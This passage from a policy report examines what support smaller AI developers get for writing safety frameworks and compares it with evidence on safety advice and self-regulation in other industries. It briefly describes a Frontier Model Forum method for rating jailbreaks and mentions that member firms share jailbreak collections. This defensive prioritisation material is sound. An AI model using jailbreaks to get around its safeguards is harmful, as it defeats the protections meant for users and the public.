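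No small firm could support a figure such as 1 in 10 million, and the leading companies would struggle too. The paper accepts that early safety cases may need broad objectives without numbers. It also allows arguments that compare one system with another, which would suit a firm using G42's shortcut.

Firms behind the frontier can argue that their model is unable to cause serious harm, which is the kind of argument researchers understand best. A company with a dangerous model has to prove instead that its safeguards will hold, which is much harder.

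In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving of AISI, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways in which a model could contribute to a serious attack, chooses tasks to represent them, sets the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. Anyone can use the template, and it mainly supplies knowledge. There is no public record of a firm without a safety framework completing it. Researchers are still debating the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which cites the template, proposes rethinking the foundations of these safety cases, so a firm that uses the template now may have to revise its work.

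A case study would show a firm how much evidence is enough. A government could commission a complete safety case for an imaginary company with 20 employees and publish it with the reviewers' criticisms. This would probably be more useful to a start-up than another general guide, and it wouldn't reveal any company's secrets.

The GovAI paper says the cost of safety cases is bearable because only a few fairly rich companies make frontier models. This reasoning does not apply to a start-up with ten employees, so subsidised templates matter more for small firms than for frontier developers.

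Templates reduce the work of writing a safety case but not the work of reviewing it. The GovAI paper reports that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that experience in other industries points to errors and confirmation bias when reviewers are weak. Templates could make these problems worse by letting a firm fill in every box without thinking hard about any of them, so a government that pays for templates also needs to pay for some reviewers.

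### What universities can offer

Universities' most widely used contribution is free benchmarks. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Cornell created LiveCodeBench, and researchers at Stanford created Cybench. Magic, a firm behind the frontier, has a safety policy that depends entirely on a LiveCodeBench score. An open benchmark saves developers money, and they can use it without anyone's permission. But its questions can end up in a model's training data, and then the score no longer reflects the model's real ability.

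Some universities also publish guides to managing risk. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has adapted the US government's general AI risk framework for developers of general-purpose models. Researchers there have recommended thresholds for intolerable risks. Tse and colleagues cite those recommendations when they argue that an open-weight developer needs a different margin of safety.

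Other academic research gives small developers methods they can use directly. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material from training data one of the most durable protections for open-weight models. Recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them dangerous skills far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering suits a firm that trains its own model from scratch, but it doesn't help one that starts from another developer's weights. It also can't stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents to work with.

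Universities also train people who could become evaluators, but slowly, and a start-up then has to compete for them with the leading companies.

A small firm could instead get a few days' help from an academic. A biologist could explain where a novice gets stuck, and a security researcher could choose a suitable set of hacking tasks. Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, who led a survey of unsolved problems with open-weight models, for feedback on their guide. Naver lists a policy group at Seoul National University as a partner. These examples involve established organisations with good contacts, and no university is known to run a service that matches its experts with unknown start-ups.

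### Non-profits that help with the document

METR offers the most direct help. Besides providing free templates, it invites "frontier AI labs exploring frontier AI safety policies" to get in touch for a conversation, and mentions no fee. It doesn't say whether a firm behind the frontier counts as a frontier lab, although one of its templates is for such firms. G42 credits METR as a collaborator, but METR has not published a list of the companies it has advised or said what happened to their drafts.

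A firm that prefers to work alone can copy from other companies' frameworks. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks groups their wording by subject. Copying helps most with governance, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the EU code's rules on who makes decisions and who is responsible.

SaferAI offers a free risk management method. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the method's four components, on which SaferAI later based its scoring, and explains how to apply each one at different points in a system's life. Applying the method takes a lot of work, and a newcomer may learn more from SaferAI's published reasons for its scores, which show the kinds of wording that lost marks. G42 is the known user of SaferAI's work, as it is of METR's.

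Concordia AI does similar work in China. It wrote a general risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025, and the two published a second version a year later. That version has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Liu and colleagues also credit Concordia AI with running the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's first risk report. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues added 17 difficult scenarios to the laboratory's hacking benchmark.

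The guide that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai adapts this framework for open-weight models. A developer first works out what a skilled attacker could get from the weights after removing the safeguards and training the model further. It then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access before anyone else.
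- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Under the guide, a model well below the closed frontier needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry, while one that surpasses the frontier needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. The guide recommends an overall judgement to sort models into these zones and gives no test-score cutoffs. Z.ai would therefore still have to choose its own limits and name the people who apply them. It is not known to have published a framework that does so.

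This is still the best record of a developer without a framework taking part in such work. Another such developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has contributed indirectly through a July 2026 post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Tse and colleagues cite in support of releasing weights in stages.

One objection to this kind of help is that advisers may later have to judge their own work. SaferAI helped G42 and then graded its framework. Concordia AI runs a platform that its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes as an effort to evaluate models independently. If the platform tests Z.ai's next model, Concordia AI will be judging its co-author. METR advises companies, compares their frameworks and tests their models. An adviser in this position might be too generous or overlook the same gaps it missed while advising.

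It would be a mistake to stop advising for this reason, because so few organisations know how to do it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that the most independent reviewers often have less time and less practical knowledge. It suggests several separate roles for outsiders, such as supplying evidence, answering a reviewer's questions or arguing that a system is dangerous. The same division would work for frameworks. An organisation that helped write one could leave the scoring to somebody else or, if nobody else is available, declare its role beside the score. SaferAI declared its work for G42, but in a footnote to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a reader of the rankings could easily miss.

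Help can also make a weak document look more credible, as with Cohere's, which thanks reviewers from two respected organisations. METR tries to avoid this by stating that it does not endorse the policies it lists. An adviser could go further and agree with the company in advance to publish a short note on which advice the company rejected. Some companies would refuse this, in which case the adviser could still help but not let the company use its name.

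The guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai has a related weakness, because it presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. According to the guide, Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The guide's source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August 2026. Axios reported that the company announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights that same day. Because the statement dates from the start of the delay, it can't show what the tests found or whether Z.ai finished them.

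### The leading companies' club

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share much of their safety work through the Frontier Model Forum. By July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 short briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as basic security, thresholds, outside assessment and testing for severe risks in several languages. The work on testing in several languages could help firms like G42 that build models for Arabic or Hindi speakers.

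The papers are free and mainly provide knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the parts of a safety framework is meant partly for firms that want to write their own. But none of the 23 titles is about firms behind the frontier, and there is no public record of such a firm using the papers to write a framework.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a way to rate jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A company with two security engineers could use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Outsiders can comment on the method until 21 December 2026, which gives small developers an unusual chance to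 influence one of the Forum's documents.

Developers without a frontier model can read the Frontier Model Forum's papers but can't join it. According to its *Membership* page, a company must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have published guidelines for evaluating and limiting the models' risks, have a review process that can delay a release, support safety research and commit to at least three years of funding. A rich laboratory with a frontier model but no published guidelines is therefore ineligible too. The Forum had the same six members when its executive director testified to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026) as it had in May 2024.

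Members of the Frontier Model Forum get help that outsiders don't. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information on weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models respond to risky questions about biology and hacking.

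The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That could help a well-funded laboratory close to the frontier, but a small firm would have to wait. No results from such a trial are publicly known.

The Forum has good reason to be careful, because a biology test can show someone which problems to solve, and the risk of a leak grows with every company that holds a copy. A leaked test also becomes useless if developers train on it, deliberately or not. But a newcomer could benefit without a copy if the test's owner ran it on the newcomer's model and returned only the scores, with a warning if the model did dangerously well. The newcomer would have to trust the tester with access to an unreleased model, so a government institute would probably be a better tester than a group of the newcomer's competitors.

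The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, and most American brokers must belong to it. A voluntary body could publish useful standards, but firms could ignore them. If customers came to require its approval, high fees could also keep small developers out.

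In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies announced a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Like the Seoul commitments, it began with the leading companies, and firms that are still catching up will need somebody to explain which parts apply to them.

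Other large companies support newcomers in ways that have little to do with safety frameworks. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition to develop open frontier models through shared expertise, data and computing power. Its first eight members include Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, none of which is known to have published a framework. Newcomers are already getting direct help to build stronger models, so refusing them a biology test or a template out of worry about competitors would do little to slow them down.

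### What nobody supplies

Existing support is strongest on published knowledge. The table shows where a firm behind the frontier would find little or nothing else.

| What the firm needs | Nearest existing help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money for evaluators and tests | Free software and plans for public computing | A grant for carrying out a safety framework |
| Sensitive biology and hacking tests | Datasets developed through the Frontier Model Forum | A way for non-members to have their models tested |
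| An outside test before release | British and American government testing | A service for models that are not among the strongest |
| Strong protection for weights | Published security advice | Shared secure computers or a shared security team |
| Evidence from human volunteers | The 2025 trial of leading closed models | A comparable trial of open models that start-ups build on |
| Advice over several years | METR, SaferAI and the AI Office | A guaranteed number of places for small developers |

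The most efficient addition would probably be full testing, including on biology, of each leading open-weight model that other companies build on. CAISI already does much of this for hacking, and the tests would not favor any one competitor.

Security is harder to share. A small laboratory could rent protected computers from a specialist. But a facility that held several companies' model weights would attract more capable attackers than any one company would, so it would need stronger protection than any of them could justify alone.

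Hardly any organisations keep useful records of the help they give, and none publishes how many firms without a framework asked for help, what they wanted or whether they later published anything. An anonymised annual count would take METR or the AI Office very little work and would help answer the question AISI asked in 2024.

This support does little to persuade developers that lack the will to adopt a safety framework, although a generous offer can expose them. Suppose a government offered free testing and a year's salary for an evaluator to any small developer that published a framework within six months. A firm that refused could no longer blame the cost. For Mistral, IBM or Samsung, the money would make little difference, and pressure would have to come from someone they depend on. Some of the newcomers depend on Nvidia, which has its own safety framework and could ask the members of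 its coalition to publish one before they get more computing power.

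## Does advice make small firms safer? Studies from other industries

AI advisers publish too little about the firms they help, so no one can compare those firms with similar ones that had no help. Researchers have made this comparison in other industries for decades, in studies of government advisers who visit small workplaces and of a chemical industry programme that required written safety plans.

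### Free advice for small employers

An American employer who is worried about a hazard can ask for a consultation. *Impact of enforcement inspections and consultation visits on claims rates* (Foley, Silverstein and Fan, 2007) describes this as help with correcting hazards and rule violations, without the threat of a penalty. The service is free, confidential and meant for small and medium-sized businesses, with priority for dangerous worksites. Advisers made more than 30,000 visits in the 2010 fiscal year, according to Safety News Alert's *10-year study*. Inspections differ because employers don't request them and may be fined.

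Washington State has studied both kinds of visit since 2002. The latest report, *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025), covers 17,999 firms with one location and at least five full-time workers. Foley measured how each firm's rate of injury claims changed from the year of a visit to the next year, adjusting for the firm's size and earlier claims.

| Average change in claims rate | Fixed sites, 21 yearly studies | Fixed sites, latest five years | Non-fixed sites, 21 yearly studies | Non-fixed sites, latest five years |
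|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an inspection | -15.2% | -21.8% | -9.4% | -6.8% |
| After a consultation | -12.6% | -21.3% | +1.0% | +13.8% |
| No visit | -2.8% | -1.2% | -3.1% | -3.1% |

At fixed sites such as factories, advice appears to reduce workers' compensation claims almost as much as inspection does. In industries such as construction and transport, where work moves between sites, claims rose slightly after consultations, but the latest report covers only 42 consultations of that kind, and the results vary a lot from year to year. According to Safety+Health's *Inspections, consultations continue to drive down workers' comp rates in Washington state*, claims at small fixed-site workplaces fell by 58.2% after a consultation, though this figure also comes from a single year.

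These figures probably overstate how much the advice helps. An owner who asks for advice may already have decided to fix something. Other owners ask after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better even without advice. Adjusting for past claims corrects some of the second problem but none of the first. Foley also works for the department that runs the visits. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* warns that even careful matching can give highly inaccurate results when the inspected firms were not chosen at random.

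Visits by a state insurer had more mixed results. Robins, Naber and Moore compared 4,606 employers that received safety visits with similar employers that didn't, using claims from 2004 to 2017. After the visits, the number of claims rose slightly relative to the other employers, but the cost of claims fell. Each visit up to the fourth reduced costs further, so a single conversation may not be enough.

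### What happened when researchers chose firms at random

California's safety agency selects some workplaces for inspection at random, so inspected workplaces should be largely similar to those that were eligible but not chosen. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces from each group. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (with a plausible range of 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

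That is good evidence for inspections, but the California agency was not testing advice. A Norwegian trial tested both inspections and advice. Researchers randomly assigned local authorities' home-care services to an inspection, a half-day workshop led by labour inspectors, or neither, and 96 authorities took part. At the workshops, managers and staff presented problems from their own workplace and the inspectors advised them.

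In *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022), participants surveyed a few months after the visits rated the inspections and the workshops about equally useful (4.1 and 3.9 out of 5). But 97% of managers in the inspection group had taken or planned safety measures, compared with 78% in the workshop group and 81% in the group that got neither. People can evidently like advice and learn from it without doing more than they would have done anyway. The inspected managers had less choice, because inspectors found violations serious enough for a formal order in 28 of the 29 authorities they visited.

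Only 124 managers answered that question, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the workshops. The trial also doesn't show that either approach made staff healthier. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, found no significant effect on sick leave or self-rated health. The pandemic disrupted the follow-up, and about two-thirds of the staff who answered the first questionnaire later dropped out.

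The researchers had also planned to include an online tool that turned a manager's checklist answers into an action plan, with deadlines and a named person for each measure. This tool would have closely resembled a template for a safety framework. They dropped it before the trial began because too few authorities had joined to fill four groups.

Wider research also supports inspections more than advice. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, by Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), covers 43 studies selected from almost 12,000 search results. The Institute for Work & Health's summary, *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), reports strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not, and no evidence that consultation had an effect. Tompa cautioned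 that more extensive advice than these studies covered might work better.

Advice may improve safety more when it comes with an inspection. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which inspections were better at prompting safety measures when managers had a consultation afterwards. It also cites a study in which repeat violations became more common after inspections at firms with up to 20 employees, but less common at firms with 250 or more. Large firms often employ safety specialists who can act on what an inspector finds. A small firm may need someone to show it how to do that, which is the best argument in this research for offering advice as well as enforcement.

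### Written plans in the chemical and meat industries

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry's trade association, resembles the Seoul commitments more closely than a factory visit does. The association created it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was suffering after disasters such as the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt it. The programme requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train staff, but it doesn't specify how safe a plant must be (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). In the 1990s members graded their own progress, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

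*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other firms. King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Members started out dirtier than non-members and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, and less confident that it slowed it down. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half in the same period, so the programme would have looked very successful to anyone who studied only its members.

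A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched similar plants, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same starting rate. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making firms join the programme. If that pressure also made managers more careful in general, the estimate is too high.

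One possible reason for the different results is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. So a firm has its own reasons to follow good advice about explosions.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had wanted for years. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and finds no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan without improving it.

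King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one run by American nuclear power companies, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear programme had the backing of a government regulator. Its organisers twice gave the regulator their own assessments, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The nearest equivalent to METR's template comes from the meat industry. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to have a written plan for finding and controlling food safety hazards, and gave very small plants until 2000 to comply. It also published model plans for common types of product. A plant making sausages could adapt a finished example, but it still had to work out which hazards applied to its own process.

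It is hard to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the law. The law required every plant to have a plan, and government inspectors checked it. A firm that downloads METR's template usually has neither a legal duty nor an inspector, so even a large improvement in food safety would be weak evidence of what a voluntary template can do.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Researchers can learn what makes factories safer because factory injuries are common. If one AI developer in 1,000 contributed to a catastrophe each year, and good advice halved that risk, a one-year trial would need about 47,000 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so nobody will ever run one. The effect sizes from California and Washington also can't be applied to AI, even as rough guesses.

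Factory advisers also know much more about which remedies work. They can tell an owner that a guard on a saw will prevent injuries, but nobody can tell an AI developer how much a model's lower score on a biology test reduces the chance of an attack. The main exception is the security of model weights, because computer security has established remedies and a firm can count how often hired attackers get in before and after it follows the advice. Experience from other industries is therefore a better guide to this part of a framework than to the rest.

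An employer often saves money by preventing injuries, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it. In this respect, severe AI risk is more like pollution than like an explosion at the firm's own plant, and voluntary programmes did worst on pollution. Advice alone may therefore change AI developers' behaviour even less than it changes employers'.

The finding about penalties probably applies, but only where an inspector would have something definite to check. Smoking bans reduced exposure to second-hand smoke, and Tompa suggests that they worked partly because anyone can see whether a workplace is complying. A rule requiring a developer to publish its score on a named test before each release would be similarly easy to check. It would be harder to check whether the developer had followed a rule to make a serious effort at elicitation, and an inspector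 without specialist skills would probably check the paperwork instead.

The American consultation service also shows how a regulator can make it safer to ask for help. A small AI developer with a worrying test result may hesitate to show it to the EU's AI Office, which can fine the company as well as advise it. The firm could be more willing to ask if the advisers promised not to pass on what they learn. However, the studies don't test whether confidentiality makes advice more effective. Complete secrecy would also be dangerous if the advisers discovered that a model could help someone build a weapon.

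The problem of volunteers is at least as serious in AI, because a company that seeks help, as G42 did, may already care more about the result. If an adviser has more applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the firms it helped with those it did not. Suppose 20% of firms would complete a proper round of dangerous-capability tests without help, and 50% would with help. About 39 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of AI developers, but several governments could pool their applicants.

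The trial should count tests the firms ran, with evidence an outsider could check. Asking firms whether they found the advice useful would have made the Norwegian workshops look like a success, and counting written plans would have done the same for Responsible Care.
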